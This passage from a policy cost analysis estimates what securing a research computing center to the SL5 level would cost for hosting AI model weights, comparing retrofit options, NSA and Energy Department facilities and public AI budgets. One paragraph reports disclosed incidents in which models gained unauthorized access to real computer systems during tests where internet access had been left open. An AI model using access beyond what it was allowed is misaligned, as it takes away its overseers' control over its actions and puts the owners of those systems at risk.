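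The sooner the old machines were due for replacement, the less of the $200 million should count as a cost of security. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion if it lasts three. Scaled down to 5 megawatts, that difference is $30 million a year, more than double the middle estimate of the yearly cost of running all the security measures.

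Testing is a small share of the middle estimate, but the choice of test could change the total by $63 million. A state-level test costs $10.5 million more than a bank-style one, and the center would pay for six, including the one before opening. A center could avoid this cost if the government ran and paid for the tests.

Each extra 1,000 square feet inside the secure boundary adds about $1.9 million, assuming the underlying ordinary office cost stays at $552 per square foot. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *SAS Standard Design Program Areas v17* gives reference prices of $350 per square foot for a military weather support facility and $487 for a division or corps headquarters, both for construction centered on October 2023. At those prices, without adjusting for size, the secure room would cost $20.3 million or $28.2 million. The choice of reference building therefore affects the cost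 less than doubling the area would.

The cheapest way to reduce the area inside the boundary is probably to move out people and equipment that don't need to be there. Spare parts, most of the cooling equipment, and offices for staff who never use the SL5 network can stay outside.

### Why a small center pays more per accelerator

The middle estimate is about $38,000 per accelerator over five years, roughly three-quarters of the price of a new one. A larger center would pay much less per accelerator because many of the costs barely depend on the number of machines.

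In the middle estimate, about $87 million of the five-year total does not depend on the machine's size. This covers staff, the network, monitoring, testing, and the laboratory work and reference servers for inspections. Two analysts can watch 50 servers or 500, a red team has to plan a break-in either way, and the center needs the same one-way links and engineers to install them. The other $64 million, or about $16,000 per accelerator, grows with the machine, because more servers need more floor space, racks, inspections and replacements.

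| Accelerators | Fixed costs | Costs that grow | Five-year total | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $86.8 million | $6.4 million | $93.2 million | $233,000 |
| 4,000 | $86.8 million | $64.3 million | $151.1 million | $37,800 |
| 40,000 | $86.8 million | $643.0 million | $729.8 million | $18,200 |

The last row is too low, since a center with 40,000 accelerators would need more operators and its monitoring center would be busier. The first row is probably too low as well, because small secure rooms cost more per square foot. With the highest threat category and full shielding, USACE's factors add 3.2 times the ordinary office cost for a SCIF under 5,000 square feet, but 2.7 times for one over 50,000 square feet.

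This pattern favors a few shared centers over many small ones. Ten universities that each secured 400 accelerators would together pay $932 million over five years, about six times as much as one center with 4,000. But a single center would put everything in one place for an attacker to target, and most of its users would have to travel.

### Four possible scopes

The table compares the full retrofit with a lower security target, a small enclave for running finished models, and a new building. The estimate for lost computing time uses the 30-percentage-point fall in usage and the price of $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier.

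| Scope | One-time | Yearly | Five-year total | Computing time lost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 for the whole center | $13.9 million | $7.4 million | $50.9 million | Little |
| Inference-only enclave of 50 servers | $47.2 million | $10.1 million | $97.7 million | $10.5 million |
| Full retrofit | $87.6 million | $12.7 million | $151.1 million | $105.0 million |
| New building | $135.3 million | $12.7 million | $198.8 million | $105.0 million |

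The SL3 estimate has the weakest basis of the four. The program for NIST's July workshop included a talk by Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard", but neither the standard nor a price for it appears to be public, so the $50.9 million is based entirely on assumptions. It covers 20 staff, $2.0 million for better doors and access controls, the low estimate for the network, the full monitoring setup, inspection of 50 servers and a bank-style test every year. It excludes the SCIF construction, the shielding and the new accelerators.

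A center at SL3 should stop the criminals and insiders in RAND's third class of attacker. Researchers could keep their remote logins, so the center would remain useful to most of them. But SL3 security would not be designed to stop even a routine operation by a foreign intelligence service. A developer that protected its own copy of a model against states would have little reason to put another copy there.

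SL4 is harder to price because it adds limits on output and more layers of protection without necessarily requiring a SCIF. If the center also built the unshielded version of the secure room, at $23.2 million, the five-year total would be about $74 million. The center should then withstand a state's standard operations, but not its top-priority ones.

The inference-only enclave follows the general idea of RAND's secure inference data center, but RAND's published summary gives no cost for that design. The estimate assumes 4,000 square feet, 50 new servers, 30 staff and no development servers. The enclave has a tenth as many accelerators as the full retrofit but costs almost two-thirds as much, mainly because it still needs people on duty day and night.

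This enclave would protect a finished model against the strongest attackers, as far as current chips allow. The other 450 servers would stay open to everyone else, and anything on them would have only ordinary protection. The enclave would also do little to protect know-how. According to RAND, protecting that from highly capable states might require an organization to restrict its employees' remote work, travel and communication.

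Fixed software mostly rules out interpretability research. Allowing it would require the development servers and six people to review code, which would raise the five-year total to about $115 million. This is probably the best choice for a center whose purpose is research on closed models, because it costs $36 million less than the full retrofit and loses about a tenth as much computing time.

The full retrofit makes sense when the experiments need protection as well as the weights. Researchers could work with far more machines inside the air gap, and their code, data and results would stay there too. But the old walls could contain a hidden device. The $151.1 million estimate assumes the hall is empty when work begins. If the center had to close a working machine room, the $222 million of lost computing time estimated earlier would make the retrofit much more expensive than a new building.

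A new building avoids most of those problems. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later.

A 5-megawatt building would cost about $53.5 million, excluding servers, networking and supporting power infrastructure. This is based on the property company JLL's 2025 estimate of about $10.7 million per megawatt, cited in PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). A small center may pay more per megawatt, since JLL's average describes commercial construction and not a single 5-megawatt hall. The upgrade's total also assumes the center can move 450 of its old servers into the new building. Buying all 500 servers new would add $180 million.

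A new building would not protect the center against a bribed employee or a backdoor in a chip any better than a retrofit would.

### Nevo's proposal and its tens of billions

The only published cost estimate for SL5 facilities appears to be Nevo's. In 2025 he proposed that the US government build them in three steps and estimated that the last step would cost "tens of billions".

The proposal begins with a feasibility study by the Defense Department, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the NIST office that works with AI companies). They would examine whether existing government and commercial facilities could be retrofitted, and set out detailed construction requirements, the legal powers needed and ways to run the sites.

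Either department would then build or fund small inference-only pilots to test security technologies, train staff and find design problems before full-scale construction. The pilots would also do real work for government clients and, in an emergency, house models found after training to be critical to protect.

If the pilots succeeded, one of the departments would lead construction of the full-scale facilities. The Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, the intelligence agencies, AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and specialized builders would take part. The government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Only vetted people needed to operate the facilities could enter.

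Nevo wants SL5 to be available to the country before the country needs it. A research center could benefit from the first two steps even if Congress never paid for the third. The center could volunteer its hall for the feasibility study, reuse the pilots' designs, or host a pilot.

It would be a mistake to scale the tens of billions down to a research center, because Nevo gives no itemized budget, number of sites or amount of computing power. If the program cost $30 billion for 1 gigawatt, a 5-megawatt center's share would be $150 million. That is almost exactly the middle estimate here, but the match is a coincidence that depends on assuming 1 gigawatt. If the same money paid for 5 gigawatts, the size of the clusters that IFP proposes, the share would be $30 million, which wouldn't cover five years of salaries.

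Much of the cost may also be unrelated to security. At the $40 million per megawatt assumed here for servers, a 1-gigawatt facility would need $40 billion for servers alone. A research center that keeps most of its existing machines avoids most of that expense. But a small center needs almost as many guards, analysts and testers as a much bigger one, so its security would cost far more relative to its size.

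### What a comparable classified facility cost

The best public comparison is the National Security Agency's High Performance Computing Center-2 at Fort Meade, Maryland. The Department of Defense's *FY 2012 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* requested authorization to spend $860.6 million on it. According to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013), the center was to have 600,000 square feet, including 70,000 for computers, and to be complete in 2016. The engineering firm Timmons Group puts its computing capacity at 60 megawatts. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a page by Kiewit, one of the builders, says the center has TEMPEST protection and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

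The Fort Meade authorization works out to $14.3 million per megawatt. For the example facility, the new building and its secure room together cost $85.5 million, or $17.1 million per megawatt. The Fort Meade price is more than a decade older, so it needs updating. JLL's average rose 39 percent, from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $10.7 million in 2025. Applying only that increase to Fort Meade gives $19.9 million per megawatt, or about $100 million for 5 megawatts.

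The building estimate is therefore about 14 percent below the updated figure. That is reasonably close for two different methods, but the comparison is rough because Fort Meade is 12 times larger, which should reduce its cost per megawatt. It also has a lot of office and support space, backup generators and its own substation, some of which the example facility wouldn't need.

The result also depends on the price used. Hensel Phelps, the other main builder, lists the contract to design and build the center at $564.7 million, or $9.4 million per megawatt. The per-megawatt price is below the 2025 commercial average for a data center without SCIF walls. The authorization is the better figure for a budget because it covers more than a single contract.

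Dice's *NSA Building Massive Datacenter in Maryland* (2013) reports a budget of $895.6 million, including $15.1 million for building security and $21.7 million for perimeter security. These two items probably cover guard posts, fences and alarms, with the shielding and secure walls included in the price of the building. That they make up only 4 percent of the budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the $32 million for securing a much smaller hall is far too high.

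USACE's factors provide a check on this. At 2012 prices, with the highest threat category and full shielding, they give about $48 million for Fort Meade's 70,000 square feet of computer space, or 6 percent of the authorization. Building all 600,000 square feet to the same standard would cost $409 million, almost half the authorization. The $48 million is plausible, but $409 million would leave little money for a 60-megawatt data center. The Fort Meade budget is therefore consistent with the $32 million only if the strictest construction covered a limited part of the site.

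Dice also mentions a $127 million contract with BAE Systems for Fort Meade's network, including management tools and custom software. Scaled by computing power, that would be $10.6 million for the example facility, compared with $14.8 million in the middle estimate. A small center should pay more than its proportional share, so the two figures are fairly consistent.

Dark Reading's *Army Awards $1.2 Billion NSA Data Center Contract* describes another classified center from the same period. The NSA planned it for Tier 3 reliability, which lets technicians maintain any part without shutting down the computers. A research center can usually schedule a day of downtime, so it could save money on backup equipment that the NSA had to buy.

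These government projects are older than the current AI hardware. Amazon has announced a newer one, an investment of up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, with construction due to start in 2026. It spans Amazon's Top Secret and Secret regions and its less restricted GovCloud regions. The full amount works out to about $38 million per megawatt, slightly less than the $40 million assumed here for servers alone. Amazon can buy in much larger quantities than a university, and it may spend less than the full $50 billion. Still, the comparison suggests that $200 million for 500 servers is more likely too high than too low.

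## How the cost compares with security budgets and public AI funding

Running the example facility's security would cost $12.7 million a year, about two-thirds of what the US Department of Energy spends on security at an average science laboratory. Over five years, the upgrade would cost about three-quarters as much as the facility's computers. But its average cost of $30.2 million a year is only 2.5 percent of the $1.2 billion the department has requested for a new AI office.

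These comparisons use the middle estimate of $151.1 million over five years. The budget figures are for US fiscal years, which start on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

### Security at the science laboratories

The Department of Energy's Office of Science oversees ten national laboratories, whose large research machines are open to outside scientists. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) lists $190.0 million for security at these laboratories and three federal facilities in fiscal 2026, and requests $202.5 million for 2027.

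| Security spending | 2026, provided | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $82.5 million | $89.1 million |
| Guards | $57.4 million | $59.6 million |
| Alarms, fences and access systems | $20.7 million | $21.0 million |
| Vetting of staff and visitors | $10.7 million | $11.1 million |
| Program management | $9.4 million | $11.8 million |
| Handling of sensitive information | $5.8 million | $6.0 million |
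| Accounting for controlled materials | $3.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Total | $190.0 million | $202.5 million |

Part of the cybersecurity money pays for watching "advanced persistent threats", skilled hacking groups that try to stay inside a network for a long time. The Department of Energy says these groups try to steal its research, including work on AI and high-performance computing. The laboratories therefore already face some of the attackers that would want model weights, but their networks stay connected to the outside. The department's priorities include multifactor login, encryption, better logging and "zero trust", which means checking every request, even from inside the network. An SL5 center would need an air gap on top of measures like these.

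The $190.0 million also has to pay for protecting about 1,500 buildings and more than 94,000 people, including visiting researchers, which works out to about $127,000 per building and $2,000 per person. The example facility would spend 100 times that per-building amount on a single hall, and about $318,000 for each of the 40 people with access. The laboratories can spend less without being careless, because most of their buildings contain nothing that a state would mount a top-priority operation to steal. The gap does mean that SL5 would be a new kind of expense for them.

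Staffing differs in the same way. The Office of Science has about 170 cybersecurity professionals, or 13 for each laboratory and federal facility, while the example facility needs ten analysts to watch one hall around the clock.

The laboratories' budget also provides a check on the payroll estimate. About 90 percent of the physical security budget goes to labor, and the 2027 request would support nearly 550 people. If all the labor money pays for those people, the cost is about $186,000 each ($113.4 million × 0.9 ÷ 550). The estimate for the example facility assumes an average of $200,000, with about $177,000 for guards, operators and analysts. These figures are close, so the payroll estimate, the largest item in the five-year total, is probably not far off.

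### How much one laboratory spends

Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge receive 73 percent of the Office of Science's computing research money, so they are the most natural comparisons for a research computing center. In 2026, the Department of Energy allotted $10.1 million for security at Argonne, $8.0 million at Berkeley and $31.7 million at Oak Ridge.

These figures appear to leave out cybersecurity. The Department of Energy did not assign $82,497,000 of its 2026 security budget to any site, exactly the amount it lists for cybersecurity. If the ten laboratories shared this money equally, each would get about $8.2 million more, but a large laboratory probably gets more than a small one.

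Oak Ridge's security budget is larger partly because it pays for things unrelated to computers, such as armed officers who protect nuclear material in one of its buildings.

Two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, spend far more. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The department's *DOE Laboratory Tables* list $100.6 million for physical security at Livermore in 2026 and $156.3 million at Los Alamos. Livermore's figure is almost as much as the $107.5 million that the entire Office of Science has for all security except cybersecurity. The tables also list $84.4 million for information technology and cybersecurity combined at Livermore and $40.8 million at Los Alamos, so some of that money probably pays for ordinary computer support.

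| Laboratory | Security budget, 2026 | Example facility's $12.7 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | $16.2 million | 78% |
| Argonne | $18.3 million | 69% |
| Oak Ridge | $39.9 million | 32% |
| Livermore | $185.0 million | 7% |
| Los Alamos | $197.1 million | 6% |

The first three rows include the assumed share of cybersecurity money.

A weapons laboratory could therefore afford the yearly cost much more easily than Berkeley or Argonne could. Los Alamos has requested an increase of $16.3 million for information technology and cybersecurity in 2027, which is more than the example facility's yearly cost. A weapons laboratory could also use guards it already employs. If it didn't have to hire the ten guards in the staffing plan, the yearly cost would fall from $12.7 million to about $10.7 million. But outside researchers, especially those from other countries, would probably find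 it harder to work there than at an open science laboratory.

The science laboratories have little spare money for a project like this. The Office of Science's security budget was $190.0 million in both 2025 and 2026. In its *FY 2026 Safeguards and Security Budget Request*, the department warned that flat funding would delay the replacement of old systems. The 2027 request adds $12.5 million for all 13 sites, slightly less than the example facility would need each year. The department has already promised that increase to other uses, including higher wages, a federal reporting requirement and early security work for its AI program. None of the ten laboratories would get a larger allotment.

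### Universities and AI companies

It is hard to say what a typical university spends on computer security. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, collects spending figures by type of service, but only members can read its *2026 Core Data Service Almanac* (2026). A member university could use the almanac to work out its own ratio.

As a rough comparison, securing the example facility to SL5 would cost $12.7 million a year, about 18 times OmniSOC's $689,280 estimate for the first year of round-the-clock monitoring at a university. Monitoring is only part of a university's security spending, so the ratio to its full security budget would be lower. Even if that budget were five times the monitoring estimate, securing one computing hall would cost almost four times as much as securing the rest of the university.

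Universities are also short of money. In 2025, EDUCAUSE described institutions expecting budget cuts and resource shortages. Walters's *Budget Pressures in Higher Education*, which introduces a survey of more than 100 higher education technology leaders from December 2025 and January 2026, similarly reports rising operating costs and uncertain funding. A university under such pressure would probably host model weights only if someone else paid for the security.

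AI companies rarely publish what they spend on security, but Anthropic has described one large effort. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a push in early April to strengthen its defenses and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished their assigned work by early summer.

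Anthropic did not put a price on this work. If the 150 engineers spent three months on it and cost $300,000 a year each, as assumed for engineers at the example facility, their time cost $11.3 million. If engineers at a leading AI company cost twice as much, it cost $22.5 million. These amounts would cover roughly one or two years of security at the example facility. They exclude the researchers, the delayed products and the company's permanent security staff. The effort involved almost as many people as the Office of Science employs in cybersecurity at all its sites, although some of the engineers worked on reliability or privacy instead.

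Much of Anthropic's work met the needs of a company whose systems are connected to the internet. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old configurations. It did not describe an air gap or shielded rooms, so the effort is a poor basis for estimating what SL5 would cost a company.

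The same post gives research centers a reason to expect strict conditions from developers. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests in an outside partner's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate them from the internet by default and to check the setup before each test. A research center with a copy of the weights would also be an outside partner, and the weights are more valuable than access to a model. Developers would probably demand at least as much from the center, which would have to fund those measures.

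### The upgrade and the price of the computers

The $151.1 million upgrade is 76 percent of the $200 million that the example facility's 500 servers would cost new. The upgrade includes $20 million for new enclave servers, which are also computing hardware. Without them, security costs 66 percent as much as the 500 servers.

The percentage falls steeply as the center grows, since more than half of the middle estimate is fixed.

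| Accelerators | Price of the servers | Five-year upgrade | Upgrade as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $20 million | $93.2 million | 466% |
| 4,000 | $200 million | $151.1 million | 76% |
| 40,000 | $2 billion | $729.8 million | 36% |

The estimates for a center of the example's size also vary widely, from 43 percent of the price of the servers to 232 percent. The high estimate includes replacing all the servers. Without that, it is 132 percent.

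This ratio can help a government plan a new machine. A government that budgets $200 million for servers and nothing for security may later need another $131 million over five years to protect them to SL5. If it includes security from the start, it could buy a smaller machine instead. For example, a fixed budget of $331 million could cover 4,000 accelerators at SL5 or about 6,600 with ordinary protection.

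### Requests and money actually provided

A US agency can spend only what Congress provides in an appropriation. A request from the president doesn't provide money, and neither does a law that authorizes spending up to some amount.

The amount Congress authorizes can differ considerably from the amount it provides. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* describes bills in which committees of both chambers would authorize roughly what NNSA requested for 2027. But the House committee that controls spending would provide $27.07 billion, 17 percent less than the request. If that cut applied evenly, Livermore would receive about $164 million of the $197.9 million requested for its physical security, information technology and cybersecurity, less than it received in 2026.

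The same caution applies to the Energy Department's AI plans. The department wants $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The office would manage the Genesis Mission, a national program to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI systems. The money would help buy and run AI supercomputers and improve the buildings and equipment around them.

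The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts*, which add up spending on the same subject across its offices, list $888.9 million for AI in 2026 and $1.97 billion requested for 2027. Without the new office, the 2027 request would be $769.0 million, 13 percent less than the 2026 total. The 2026 total may leave out money that the Working Families Tax Cut Act provided that year for cloud computing and AI models.

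| Department of Energy funding | Status | Amount | Five-year upgrade as a share | Average yearly cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science computing research, 2026 | Provided | $1.12 billion | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| All AI spending, 2026 | Provided | $0.89 billion | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| All AI spending, 2027 | Requested | $1.97 billion | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| New AI and quantum office, 2027 | Requested | $1.20 billion | 12.6% | 2.5% |

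The rows overlap, so the amounts cannot be added together. The last column is the better comparison because it sets one year of cost against one year of funding.

Most of the cost, however, would come before the center opens. On the middle schedule of 53 months, the $87.6 million in one-time costs would average about $20 million a year, or 1.7 percent of the new office's $1.2 billion request. After that, the yearly cost would be $12.7 million, or 1.1 percent. These percentages assume that Congress provides the full $1.2 billion every year.

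That assumption is uncertain because, according to the White House, the $1.2 billion is repurposed from an earlier infrastructure law. A one-time sum could pay for walls, shielding and equipment, but the center would have to pay its staff every year for as long as it held the weights. If the money ran out, the center might have to choose between cutting its guards and giving up the model.

Many public computing programs are much smaller than this one, so the next table gives the cost for programs of different sizes. The research enclave is the 50-server version with development machines and code reviewers, and it would cost about $115 million over five years.

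| Program's yearly funding | Full retrofit, $30.2 million a year | Research enclave, $23.0 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% | 46% |
| $100 million | 30% | 23% |
| $250 million | 12% | 9% |
| $500 million | 6% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 3% | 2% |

Securing even a small enclave would take about half the budget of a program with $50 million a year, but only a small share of a $1 billion budget. The smaller program might do better to pay for time at someone else's secure site.

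### Security in the AI budget

The Department of Energy's AI plans often mention security but don't set aside an amount for protecting model weights. The request for its new AI office is a single sum of $1.2 billion, with no separate figure for security. The AI spending listed in the department's crosscut tables includes work on protecting the power grid and on nuclear threats, but no item for protecting weights.

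The security money for the Genesis Mission is in the Office of Science's security budget. The $202.5 million request for 2027 includes money for early cybersecurity work and for checking people who want access to the American Science Cloud, the program's shared computing platform. The Department of Energy doesn't say how much would go to this work. It also doesn't say what class of attacker the platform must withstand, so Congress could fund the whole request without deciding whether any site should reach SL5.

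The upgrade's average yearly cost of $30.2 million is 2.5 percent of the AI office's request but 16 percent of the Office of Science's 2026 security budget. If the AI office chose to host weights and the security program had to pay, the cost could take money from guards or cybersecurity at laboratories that had no part in the decision. The AI office should therefore pay for security at any site where it wants to keep weights, so that it has to weigh that cost against buying more computers.

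### What the money would buy instead

Most researchers' main objection to a secure center is that they would get less computing time. At the assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the average yearly cost of the upgrade would buy 15.1 million hours, or 43 percent of what the example facility's 4,000 accelerators can supply in a year. The table adds the value of the lost use estimated earlier.

| Option | Yearly cost, including lost use | Equivalent accelerator-hours | Share of the machine's yearly capacity |
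|---|---|---|---|
| Full retrofit | $51.2 million | 25.6 million | 73% |
| Research enclave | $25.1 million | 12.6 million | 36% |

If the center spent the $151.1 million on servers instead of renting time, it could buy 377 more. That would make the machine about 75 percent larger, although the center would also need more power and cooling.

The cost per researcher is high too. If the center cleared 20 researchers in addition to its 40 staff, the full retrofit would cost $7.6 million over five years for each researcher who could work directly with the machine. That overstates the cost somewhat, because other researchers could still submit programs for the staff to run. But most of the 400 users in the earlier example, such as climate scientists, don't study closed AI models, so they would lose computing time and gain nothing from the retrofit.

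The money might also have to come from other research. The department has requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science in 2027, 13 percent less than in 2026. Funding for biological and environmental research would fall by more than half, from $854.0 million to $396.0 million, while security would be one of the few parts of the budget to grow. The department would struggle to explain to biologists who had lost grants why it was spending $30 million a year to protect a private company's model.

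A secure site would also be an awkward fit for the Genesis Mission, which aims to connect machines and data across the country. The Office of Science describes its computing facilities as open to thousands of researchers. An air-gapped site could not join that network, so most of the program's users would have no access to it.

### The case for one shared site

These objections are stronger against securing an entire general-purpose center than against securing a single enclave that serves the whole country. The White House plans to use the $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. If each needed an upgrade like the example facility's, securing all seven would cost an average of $212 million a year, or 18 percent of the request. Securing one would take 2.5 percent, and adding a small research enclave beside one would take 1.9 percent. The actual supercomputers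 may be much larger or smaller than the example, so these figures only show how quickly the cost grows with the number of secure sites.

One site would also spare universities from building their own. Researchers who needed the weights could apply for time there, as they already do for other large scientific machines, and everyone else could keep using ordinary centers.

The government may also need such a site for its own models. The Department of Energy wants to build frontier models for science and energy and is working with companies on models that improve themselves. If some of those models become valuable to foreign states, the department will have to protect their weights whether or not it also hosts a private company's. Hosting a closed model for outside study in the same enclave would then add less cost, though the developer might object to sharing a building with other organizations'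 systems.

The value of a model can justify the cost of securing a center that already has the weights. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and the upgrade costs $151.1 million. The upgrade would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of theft over five years by about 15 percentage points. If the model were worth $5 billion, a reduction of 3 points would be enough. This calculation is a poor argument for putting the weights in a center that doesn't have them, because that center can avoid the risk without spending anything by not taking them.

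Whether the money is well spent therefore depends mainly on the research. To justify the full retrofit, the research would have to produce useful results worth about $30 million a year that researchers could not get by using open models, querying a closed model or visiting the developer. Visits are the strongest alternative, because they create no extra copy of the weights and the developer already pays to protect its own. But the developer would control who came, what they could examine and perhaps what they could publish. Spending 2 or 3 percent of a billion-dollar program on the retrofit is reasonable if independent study of closed models matters enough that governments will rely on the results. If the same researchers could do nearly the same work at the developer's offices, the money would be better spent on computing time.

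The developer could also pay part of the cost. It would benefit from outside research on its model, and it has more reason than anyone to prevent a theft. The new AI office plans to work through partnerships with companies, so it could ask a developer to pay for the shielded racks or the enclave servers. The public program should keep paying the staff and choosing the researchers, because a developer that paid the salaries could close the site by withdrawing them after an embarrassing result.
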